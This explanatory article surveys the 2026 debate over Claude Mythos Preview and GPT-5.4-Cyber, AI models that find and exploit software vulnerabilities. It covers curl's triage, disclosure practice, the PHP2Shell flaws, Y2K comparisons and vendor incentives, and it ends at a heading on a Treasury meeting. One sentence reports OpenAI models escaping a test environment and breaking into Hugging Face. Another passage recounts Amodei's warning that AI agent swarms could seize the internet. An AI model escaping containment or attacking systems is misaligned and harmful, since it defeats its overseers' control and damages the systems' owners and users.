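# Reactions to GPT-5.4-Cyber and Claude Mythos: the spring 2026 debate over AI models that can hack

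## The two releases of April 2026 and the terms of the dispute

In April 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a language model that could help users break into computer systems, and neither released its model to the general public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to selected organisations that maintain important software. A week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions, for security professionals who had verified their identity. Banks, regulators, security firms, journalists and programmers spent the following weeks arguing over how dangerous such models were and who should have them. The last comparable case was in 2019, when OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

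Much of the dispute depends on how long each step takes between someone finding a flaw and everyone being safe from it. The dispute also involves a handful of security terms, nearly all of which come up in one small case from May 2026.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

curl is a free program that moves data across the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it, and its developers put the number of installations at around thirty billion. It is open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse its source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, and curl's founder and lead developer accepted. Weeks passed without access, and in the end somebody else who had the model ran it over curl's 178,000 lines and sent in a report on 6 May. The scan turned up a single low-severity problem,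 as Stenberg recalled in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

The report had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner did not intend. A progress bar that counts wrongly, for example, is a bug but not a vulnerability, because an attacker can't use it. Triage means sorting real vulnerabilities from the rest, and serious ones from trivial ones, and at curl people do it by hand. Stenberg and the security team spent several hours on the five. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, the fourth was an ordinary bug, and only the fifth was a real vulnerability. Triage was still needed in November 2026, when an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as "just bugs", though Stenberg added in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project had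 by then become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

Before the report arrived, the surviving flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, who have had no days to fix it. To do harm with it, an attacker would also have needed an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Some flaws are much harder to exploit than others. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that Anthropic's security researchers found using Mythos Preview and judged hard to turn into a working exploit. It also describes other flaws they found that led to complete control of a machine.

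Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how curl repairs a security flaw. The process starts with a report that only the reporter and the security team can see. Together they agree on a severity and write a patch, the changed code that removes the flaw. If the problem is minor, the patch goes into the public source code straight away with no mention of security. If it is serious, the team holds the patch back until about 48 hours before the next release, because a visible patch also shows where the flaw was. The flaw gets a CVE number, its entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and the team writes an advisory listing the affected versions. About a week before the release, the team warns the makers of open-source operating systems. curl normally publishes a new version every eight weeks, so a confirmed flaw seldom waits longer than that for a fix.

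Stenberg planned to publish the Mythos finding with version 8.21.0, which came out on 24 June, seven weeks after the report. The release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any earlier curl release, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. It also fixed another low-severity flaw that had been reported only twelve days earlier, on 12 June, according to the timeline in curl's *CVE-2026-12064* (2026). In that advisory, the developers ask users to upgrade or, if they can't, to apply the patch themselves, and to avoid the affected feature if they can do neither.

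Publishing a fix changes nothing inside a car or a television until somebody installs it. Security people call a flaw that is public while the old software is still running an N-day. Carlini and colleagues argue that an N-day can be more dangerous than a zero-day, since attackers can use the patch to find the bug. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 explains the industry's custom for balancing the two dangers. Finders generally keep a flaw quiet for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

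curl is a gentle example. Its developers have spent decades hunting for flaws, and SecurityWeek found no public report of anyone successfully attacking users through one. But the same scan, run on the same code by someone with other plans, would have produced the same five items, and that person would not have written to the security team. This is what people in the debate mean when they call hacking skill dual-use: useful for both defence and attack.

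### What the two models are

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic built it to write, reason and program, and did not specifically train it to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, the last meaning that the model can work through a long task without a person steering it. The connection is easier to see from how they ran their searches:

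1. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off computing environment and gave the model a short instruction that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability.
2. The model read the code, formed a guess about where a flaw might lie, and ran the program to test the guess, repeating this as often as it needed.
3. It then produced either a bug report with a demonstration or a statement that it had found nothing.
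4. A second copy of the model checked whether the reported bug was real and worth anyone's attention.

Nearly all of that is what a good programmer does when something breaks. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left the model running overnight on such a request and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. According to the researchers, the improvements that help the model write patches also help it write exploits, so Anthropic had no obvious way to keep one skill and drop the other. Any company that makes its models better at programming should expect them to get better at writing exploits too.

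Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks as a primary reason for the limited release. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview built working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had built two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic states in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling risky models. Partners who received the model had to agree to use it only for cybersecurity.

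OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber by fine-tuning GPT-5.4, a model its customers already had. Fine-tuning gives a finished model more training to change its behavior, and the main change here was to make the model refuse fewer security requests. A standard model refuses many of them because a request to demonstrate a flaw reads the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from someone about to attack the hospital. Some of OpenAI's security partners had complained about these refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI calls the retrained model "cyber-permissive". OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. The company therefore made the model available only through Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that relaxes restrictions for people who verify their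 identity.

OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber the ability to analyse compiled software. Companies generally ship their software as machine instructions, without the source code. These instructions are very hard for people to read, but a defender examining a supplier's product or a suspicious file usually has nothing else to go on. Anthropic's researchers also used Mythos Preview to analyse compiled programs, having it reconstruct plausible source code and then search that code for flaws.

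On the day GPT-5.4-Cyber came out, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison described it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos (Willison, 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*). The timing suggests this, but the comparison is a little misleading as far as the models themselves are concerned. Anthropic was announcing a new and stronger model, while OpenAI was mostly announcing new permissions for one it already had, under a program it had started in February, before the public had heard of Mythos.

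Press reports also made a misleading comparison between Anthropic's roughly 40 organisations and OpenAI's thousands of individual defenders. Anthropic named twelve launch participants, including itself, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations, according to its *Project Glasswing* announcement (2026). OpenAI hoped to bring thousands of people into Trusted Access as a whole, but it first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

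### From the March leak to GPT-5.5-Cyber

- **26 March.** *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about Claude Mythos in a data store that anyone could search, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and proposed to let defenders have it early. It wanted to give them a head start, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one. The company confirmed that it was testing such a model and blamed "human error" for the leak, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026).
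- **7 April.** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, said that it did not plan a general release, and launched Project Glasswing, the program through which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws. Its own staff had been using an early version since 24 February.
- **14 April.** OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber and widened Trusted Access for Cyber.
- **16 April.** OpenAI named 17 organisations that had signed up to Trusted Access. Five of them, among them JPMorgan Chase and Cisco, were also on Anthropic's launch list. The company had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the United States and Britain as well, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).
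- **21 April.** A handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They had reportedly not used it for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said that it was investigating a claim of access through an outside vendor's systems, a statement that appears in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).
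- **7 May.** OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. It was explicit this time that the training had mainly made the model more permissive, and that users should not expect much more capability than GPT-5.5 already had. One of its examples was a request to try a known exploit on a live internet address. GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the program and ran it against a test server, as OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows.

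### The main views and where they part

The most alarmed people feared that attackers would soon have models like Mythos Preview and could use them to find flaws in the software that runs almost everything people depend on. Anthropic had encouraged this fear by writing that the fallout "could be severe", and The Week's *The fear over Anthropic’s new AI model Mythos* described concern even among people who normally trust AI. A calmer group thought the flaws had been there for years and that the task now was the very large one of checking them, patching them and installing the patches. Anthropic had moved some way towards this view by its update of 22 May.

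Anthropic favoured giving access to a few chosen organisations whose software everyone else relies on. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier said he thought the company was trying to act responsibly, but objected that a private firm was deciding whose infrastructure gets defended first. OpenAI wanted to admit any legitimate defender who could pass an identity check. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios.

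Others were sceptical. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus guessed that the danger was "probably not as bad as they say". Stenberg, after the scan yielded one low-severity flaw, called the excitement "primarily marketing", but insisted that modern AI tools in general find far more flaws than older code analysers did. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that a large fraction of his colleagues saw roughly what they had expected.

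These people disagree partly about values, but mostly about three questions of fact. The first is how large the advance was compared with models that anyone could already use. The second is whether, if defenders get a head start, fixes reach people's machines before it runs out. The third is whether access limits remain effective when some people get around them and other developers build equally capable models. The second and third questions matter mainly if the advance was large, and anyone who thinks it was needs good answers to both before either company's plan looks sufficient.

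## The fear that AI hacking tools could bring down the internet

Public alarm about these models began before either company had announced one. On 29 March, three days after *Fortune* reported the leak of Anthropic's draft, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". After the launch, the columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in the *New York Times* that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country could hack any major infrastructure system. Cal Newport quotes the column in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* and replies that earlier models could already find and exploit flaws.

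The most dramatic headline was Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse*, and its second line warned that there might be only months to stop it. The article itself is much calmer. It notes that AI companies may gain from making their products sound dangerous, quotes Gary Marcus's doubts, and never explains how the internet would collapse. The Ringer (2026) later quoted the headline as the BBC's view, though a separate company, Our Media, publishes Science Focus under the BBC's name. According to The Week's *AI arms race*, the BBC's own reporters Liv McMahon and Joe Tidy wrote that they did not know enough about Mythos to tell whether the fears were justified.

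PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, went further in *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*. In its worst case, attackers use Mythos to freeze banks and wipe their records, cripple hospitals, and cut connections that emergency services and supply chains rely on. PauseAI conceded that a large-scale disaster might not be imminent as long as the model was not released to the public.

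A more careful case came from Gordon Goldstein, an adjunct senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, was giving his own views and not the Council's. The six reasons run roughly as follows:

- Mythos Preview can link several flaws into one attack with little human help.
- Power plants, water systems and other critical infrastructure often run old software, and are now in more danger.
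- Attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time, and automation makes this imbalance worse.
- Organisations will compete for scarce help with security, and most of the world will have to wait.
- Rival developers will probably copy the ability within months.
- AI companies are struggling to control what their models do, yet governments depend on those companies to contain the danger.

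Goldstein thought all this "profoundly dangerous", but did not predict that the internet would collapse.

### Break-ins, outages and collapse

Much of the coverage did not distinguish between outcomes that differ enormously in scale. In a break-in, someone gets into an organisation's computers, usually to steal from it. An outage is worse for the public, because a service that many people depend on stops working, perhaps for days. The internet itself would fail only if the networks that make it up stopped passing data to one another, so that people couldn't reach even services that nobody had attacked.

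PauseAI moves from wiped bank records to a widespread loss of connectivity within two paragraphs. A *Fortune* headline from October also treats damage to services that run on the internet as damage to the internet itself. Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, reported on flaws in PHP, a free programming language behind most websites, and the headline warned that they could take down 70% of the internet. That figure is a share of websites, and even if all of them went offline, the cables and routing equipment would still carry everything else. A site that a thief has broken into may well keep working normally, since the thief would want to avoid being noticed.

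### The argument in its strongest form

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, set out much of the case for alarm in October. Smith (2026), in *The internet breaks*, argued that old human-written code is full of flaws, that AI finds and exploits them cheaply, and that downloadable models put this within reach of ordinary people. With some help from Goldstein and PauseAI, the full argument goes like this:

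1. Almost everyone depends on the same software, much of it old.
2. That software contains many serious flaws that nobody has fixed.
3. AI models can find the flaws and write working exploits much faster than people can.
4. Within months, criminals and hostile governments have models that are just as good.
5. At least one of them wants mass disruption, or doesn't mind causing it.
6. The attack arrives before most people have installed the fixes.

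If criminals can get AI that writes exploits quickly, more break-ins are likely. Long outages also require someone willing to cause them and repairs that come too late. For the whole internet to fail, an attack would have to work at about the same time on very different equipment run by thousands of separate organisations.

So many organizations depend on the same software that a single fault can cause disruption worldwide. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, although no attack was involved (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). The security company Palo Alto Networks counted 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations of PHP. But those installations run on different machines with different settings, which makes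 it harder to break into all of them. The internet as a whole is even more varied, and Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify gave this as a reason to doubt that anyone could take over all of it (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The Ringer's Brian Phillips objected that many were minor or nearly impossible to exploit. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 bugs in Firefox, and as far as Phillips could tell from its published list of changes, at least three were rated "high" impact. But even a few severe flaws can be dangerous if they are in critical software such as PHP, which had two that were more than a decade old. Matthew Prince, CEO of the internet company Cloudflare, said in October that the company knew of more severe flaws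 in other critical software, according to TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026).

The PHP flaws are the best evidence that AI can speed up the building of exploits. Researchers had found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts how a research team called Calif built working exploits for them in 2026 with the help of AI. According to Forlini, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played the key role, not Mythos Preview. The exploits let an attacker run commands on somebody else's web server, and the pair of flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

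Tests in the spring had produced similar evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets models puzzles in which they must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026) reported that people who had tried the new models on real work were impressed by the speed and scale but did not see entirely new kinds of hacking.

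*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called fears of autonomous AI attacks understandable but "misplaced", because criminals were mostly using AI to do familiar things more cheaply, such as writing convincing scam emails. It added that AI was not yet producing zero-day exploits at scale. Calif's work has since made that judgement look less secure, but Calif is a team of researchers who reported their findings. CSIS was also right that a laboratory result doesn't show what criminals can do at the time.

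OpenAI caught up with Anthropic very quickly. Less than a month after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two out of ten runs of AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and Mythos Preview in three. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were perhaps six months behind. Goldstein also cited the 512,000 lines of code that Anthropic accidentally published on 31 March as evidence that such abilities get out. The example is weak because the code was for Anthropic's programming assistant, not a model.

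### Who would want to crash the internet

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Science Focus that crashing the internet is "not very useful" to the person doing it. He expected most attackers to choose profitable targets. Thieves need working banks to empty accounts, and ransom gangs need victims who can send money. Phillips agreed, calling total collapse a "fascinating premise for a TV show" and saying that theft or fraud was far more likely.

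Science Focus pointed out that hostile states and terrorists may prefer causing havoc to making money, and Bentley expected certain states to use such models against other countries. But states also use the internet themselves, including to spy. CSIS found Russia and China using AI mainly to improve reconnaissance, scam emails and influence campaigns that they were already running. A government at war might well try to shut down its enemy's banks, which was Phillips's example, but it would have little reason to shut down its own as well.

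Bentley's objection is harder to defend in the case of terrorists, who may want destruction for its own sake and have been held back partly by lacking the skills these models supply. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told Goldstein that the main worry about Mythos and its successors was that they made it much easier for non-state groups to take down critical infrastructure. If thousands of people can do that, it matters less that nearly all of them don't want to.

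The objection is also weaker for long outages than for collapse, because criminals can cause an outage without wanting one. PauseAI cites the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The attackers used ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, and caused fuel shortages along the east coast. CSIS expected AI to help moderately skilled groups the most, including the ransomware gang Akira, which had already hit more than 250 organisations. If more gangs attack more companies, they are more likely to hit one that many people depend on.

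As Sabin reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that swarms of AI agents might seize control of the whole internet within six to twelve months, using a "persistent botnet" (a botnet is a large group of hijacked machines under a single controller). Such a takeover would not require a human with a motive. The warning followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Even the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who was dismissive of stories about AI killing everyone, wrote that the industry had invented a tool that could take down the internet. In *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, O'Neil (2026) said this was the danger that AI safety researchers were failing to admit.

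Security professionals were divided. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm could already do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, noted that ordinary botnets cost almost nothing to run, while AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. A company that sells access to its model can watch for a swarm and cut it off, and attackers who run an open model have to pay for their own computers. A botnet is also useless without a working internet, so whoever controlled one, human or not, would have a reason to keep the network up. Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027, so nothing that happened in 2026 can settle the prediction.

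### What had happened by December 2026

The PHP flaws were a test of whether fixes would come too late to stop attackers. Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, the small nonprofit that maintains the language, and the two worked quietly for months with the largest web hosts so the hosts could install fixes before the flaws became public. The foundation released the patches on 21 October, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported exploitation attempts from 17 October and mass activity soon after the release. Whittaker thought that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

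America's National Security Agency advised organisations that couldn't update at once to take their systems offline. Some Dutch and Finnish agencies did so as a precaution, so defenders caused at least some of that week's outages. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks also went offline. Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, but on 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet worked. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes the episode much as its title does.

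Four days later the attacks were still increasing. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers, though their setup favoured the attacker, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organisation, although one startup owner had claimed to be a victim. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

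Whittaker, who had expected a wave of mass hacks, wrote on 30 October that it mostly hadn't happened. He credited this partly to the secret patching and partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. That luck may not last, because the head of Trail of Bits, another security firm, said it had an exploit that worked reliably on ordinary server configurations. The firm kept the exploit private.

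By the autumn, hackers were using AI to help them break into systems. Smith cites a hacker with little skill who used DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, to steal more than 5,200 student and staff records from an Indian university. But the PHP flaws had caused no known long outage of a major service by the end of October, and the internet was still running in December. Millions of websites and servers still lacked the PHP fixes when Whittaker wrote, and one security executive told SC Media UK to expect many months of new attacks on them.

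## Security vendors and the comparison with Y2K

CrowdStrike, an American company whose software detects attacks on customers' computers, expected a long period of heavy repair work rather than a sudden disaster. In early May its president, Mike Sentonas, complained to resellers that misinformation had people thinking they had "like hours before all hell's going to rain down on the internet". Sentonas thought people had six to eighteen months before a new zero-day appeared every working day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike President* (2026).

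In an interview published on 22 May, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, predicted a "Y2K moment in security", referring to the date fault that threatened computers at the start of the year 2000. He expected more patching in the next year than "in the last 30 or 40 years", as Woodburn (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike exec reveals which partners he thinks will benefit*.

Bernard had been making the comparison for about a month. In late April, in CRN's *How CrowdStrike Is Helping The Industry To Withstand AI-Driven Vulnerability Deluge*, he had spoken of "the Y2K moment of our time in security" and predicted more patching within a year than the planet had ever seen. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's founder and chief executive, instead used the phrase "the Mythos moment" when CrowdStrike (2026) published its results in June and again in August. The technology writer Anil Dash had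 made the Y2K comparison before Bernard, on 10 April, in *Y2K 2.0* (2026), and an analyst firm followed within days with Aragon Research's *You Thought Y2K Was Big?*.

The forecast is hard to check because Bernard didn't say what counts as patching. Installing one patch on a million machines could count as patching once or a million times. The same ambiguity affects his claim to CRN that a large healthcare company had found 45 million vulnerabilities in its systems. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, said in Cyber Daily's *Q&A with Adam Meyers* (2026) that the CVE catalogue gained about 48,000 entries in 2025, so most of the 45 million were probably the same flaws counted on many machines.

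### Project QuiltWorks

Bernard was also promoting a product. On 23 April CrowdStrike (2026) launched Project QuiltWorks, which it described as a coalition to find and repair the flaws that AI models were turning up. The other founding members were OpenAI, the consultancies Accenture and EY, IBM's security services and the investigations firm Kroll. A customer goes through four steps:

1. Experts review the customer's defences and estimate how much repair work it can handle.
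2. AI models scan its programs for flaws that an attacker could really exploit.
3. Specialists who attack systems for a living rank the findings by how easy each flaw is to exploit, what attackers are currently doing, and how much the business would suffer.
4. Consultants guide the repairs and report progress to the board.

CrowdStrike sells the accompanying service as a renewable twelve-month subscription. In May CrowdStrike (2026) brought insurance companies into the coalition, and by August it was extending the project to small businesses.

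Bernard admitted that customers would be unable to patch some of the vulnerabilities they found. The affected systems need to be isolated instead, so that an intruder who gets into one can't reach others.

Anthropic's rules for Project Glasswing kept Mythos Preview out of QuiltWorks, so CrowdStrike (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Bernard said this hardly mattered because the leading models now differed little and most of the value came from the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Sentonas claimed that with good prompts, Opus models could do everything people thought they needed Mythos for. Both claims suit CrowdStrike's business, since it sells a harness and could not sell Mythos. Sentonas may be nearly right about finding flaws, but his claim is harder to believe about exploiting them, because Mythos Preview far outperformed Opus 4.6,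 the model just before Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's Firefox test.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The year-2000 problem arose because computer memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved money by storing only the last two digits of a year, as the historian Zachary Loeb explains in *Y2K Sent A Warning* (2024). In 1999, a program working out the age of somebody born in 1939 would subtract 39 from 99 and correctly get 60. In 2000, it would subtract 39 from 00 and get minus 39. Some programs would then produce nonsense and others would stop working. From 1996, the US Congress held hearings on how this might affect power stations, oil imports and McDonald's.

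Everybody knew Y2K's date, so managers could plan backwards from 1 January 2000 and nobody could argue for putting the work off past that date. Sentonas's estimate for 2026 spanned a whole year, which gives a reluctant finance department plenty of room to delay. In *Every Day is Y2K*, Jonathan Blessing, who prepared the BBC's systems in the Americas for Y2K, writes that "There will be no midnight" for the new problem.

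Programmers in the 1990s also knew what they were looking for. Finding every place where a program handled a date took a lot of work, but the mistake was the same each time. Models like Mythos Preview find many kinds of flaw in many kinds of software. Dash wrote that this time "we don't know which of our systems are still using two digits".

Y2K had no attackers trying to make it worse. An organisation that repaired 99 of its 100 systems in 1999 had removed nearly all of its risk, but an attacker in 2026 will look for the one left unrepaired. Attackers also learn from the repairs. Meyers told Cyber Daily that Chinese hackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a weapon within two days, far less time than most organisations take to install a patch.

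Finally, Y2K is a strange comparison because that project ended on a known date. Once a program could handle four-digit years, the fault was gone for good. Blessing expects each new model to find flaws that the last one missed, so the repairs never finish. Bernard seems to agree, since he told CRN that the new routine was "Patch every day, all the time."

These four differences make the problem of 2026 harder, but a fifth helps. Every important Y2K date fault was going to cause trouble at about the same time, whereas attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities. Meyers therefore advises organisations to start with the flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

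### What the two efforts share

The comparison still holds in that many organisations have to do a very large repair job at once, and somebody has to pay for it. Gartner, a research firm, estimated in 1998 that fixing Y2K would cost at least $300 billion, according to The Quantum Insider's *Drawing The Lines Between Y2K And Q-Day*. Most of that money went on the kind of dull work that Meyers describes in 2026. To patch a switch, a telephone company may have to turn it off, so it needs a second switch to carry the calls, a quiet hour for the work, and a plan in case the patch goes wrong.

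Deciding what to patch first is difficult too. Meyers gave the example of two flaws in a product that lets staff connect remotely to their company's network. One let a stranger in with very limited powers, and its severity score was too low to count as urgent. The other let someone already inside take full control. Its score was high, but organisations reasoned that an attacker would need to get in first. Many put off both repairs, and attackers used the two flaws together.

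The two efforts differ in who organises them. Loeb gives much of the credit for the Y2K repairs to computer staff, whom the US government coordinated and supported. Dash thought the government had since gutted the agencies that might have led such an effort, and expected companies, universities, local governments and individual experts to organise it themselves. QuiltWorks fits that prediction, but a company coordinates work for its paying customers. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that everyone depends on, and they have no budget for a subscription. Dash called the sums pledged to help them "relatively small".

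### Success or false alarm

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued about why ever since. According to Security Intelligence, within months most people had decided that Y2K had been no big deal, and they criticised the alarmists and the money spent on precautions. Loeb and Dash both say the day was quiet because so many people had done the repairs.

The obvious way to check whether the Y2K repairs mattered is to look at those who did less. *Y2K Could Only Hurt You at Midnight* (2026), by Qtonic Quantum, reports that countries and industries that underinvested had more glitches. Qtonic sells advice on another predicted crisis, the day when quantum computers can break today's encryption, so it has an interest in Y2K having been a real threat. Even if the report is right, glitches are much less serious than the blackouts some people had predicted. The repairs could have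 prevented a lot of trouble, and the worst forecasts could still have been exaggerated.

The same argument could easily follow the scare of 2026. The PHP flaws had already raised it in October, when Whittaker attributed the lack of mass break-ins to both patching and luck. This time it may be harder to settle. The start of 2000 tested every unrepaired computer on the same night, and anyone could see the results by morning. Attackers may ignore an unpatched server for years, so a server that still runs without the patch doesn't prove the patch was unnecessary.

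Hurried repairs can also cause damage. According to Security Intelligence, many of the problems that did occur around Y2K came from the fixes, because people tested those less thoroughly. CrowdStrike's own faulty update of July 2024 hit an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices (Hetzner, *CrowdStrike CSO blasts own failure as stock plummets*, 2024), and Loeb thought the result resembled what people had feared from Y2K. If a year of record patching brings more outages like that one, sceptics will be able to blame the alarm for them.

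### What the vendors stood to gain

Investors first saw Mythos as bad news for security companies, since a model that finds flaws by itself might replace their products. Security shares fell in late March after Anthropic's draft leaked, but were recovering by 21 April. By then the television investor Jim Cramer was arguing that people who had sold CrowdStrike had made a serious mistake and that Anthropic was helping the industry, as South (2026) reports in *Jim Cramer Says People Who Sold CrowdStrike on AI Fear Made the Biggest Mistake*. The investment writer Joey Frenette, in *AI Just Put Cybersecurity Back in Rally Mode*, expected access to Mythos to improve CrowdStrike's products and let the company charge more for them.

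CrowdStrike had access to both companies' programs. Its *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) announced that the company was a founding member of Project Glasswing, and its *Frontier AI for Defenders* (2026) reported that it joined Trusted Access for Cyber nine days later. Bernard told CRN that the new models' effect on the company had been to "drive demand."

The sales figures support him up to a point. In the three months to the end of July, CrowdStrike (2026) added a record $332.8 million of net new annual recurring revenue, the increase in the yearly value of its subscriptions. That was 51% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Total revenue rose 26% to $1.47 billion. Kurtz called it the best quarter in the company's history and said that the Mythos moment had persuaded the mass market that adopting AI requires security. The company still made an operating loss of $33.2 million under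 standard accounting rules, less than a third of the loss a year earlier.

The record was also narrow. CrowdStrike had added $330.7 million in the quarter that ended in January, before the public had heard of Mythos, according to Quartr's *CrowdStrike Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026). Its pipeline of possible sales was already 49% larger than a year before. The next quarter, which ended in October, was much stronger at $419.2 million, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributed that growth to customers moving more of their security to CrowdStrike under a flexible licence. Mythos probably helped, but these figures can't show how much.

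Other security companies were just as pleased. Nikesh Arora, Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, said he had spent eight years trying to interest other chief executives in security, and that Dario Amodei had managed it with Mythos. Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, expected a long "super cycle" as customers replaced equipment too old to patch. Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave* reports both remarks, and also that Wall Street analysts kept asking whether the spending would last.

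All these companies would gain from predicting a flood of flaws whether or not one was coming, and so would Anthropic, which had a model to advertise. Their word alone is therefore weak evidence. The prediction could still be true, and the sensible response is to check it independently.

People with less to sell than the security vendors had also examined the danger. Dash made the Y2K comparison before Bernard did. Even Stenberg, who had doubts about Mythos, thought that AI tools had become much better at finding flaws. The number of recorded flaws was already rising. CrowdStrike's own people didn't always emphasize the danger either. Sentonas said that customers had no need to "drop everything", and Meyers said that a zero-day is "not that big of a deal", though his reason was that CrowdStrike catches intruders after they get in.

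The vendors' claims deserve the most doubt when they give customers a direct reason to buy something. Sentonas said most organisations would be unable to run their own security systems and would have to pay someone else to do it. His audience was companies that sell that service, and a rise in the number of flaws doesn't show that he was right.

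## Banks and financial regulators

Mythos worried financial regulators. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting about it. By mid-May, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and senior central bankers in Britain, Germany and the euro area had also spoken publicly about Mythos.

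### The Treasury meeting of 7 April

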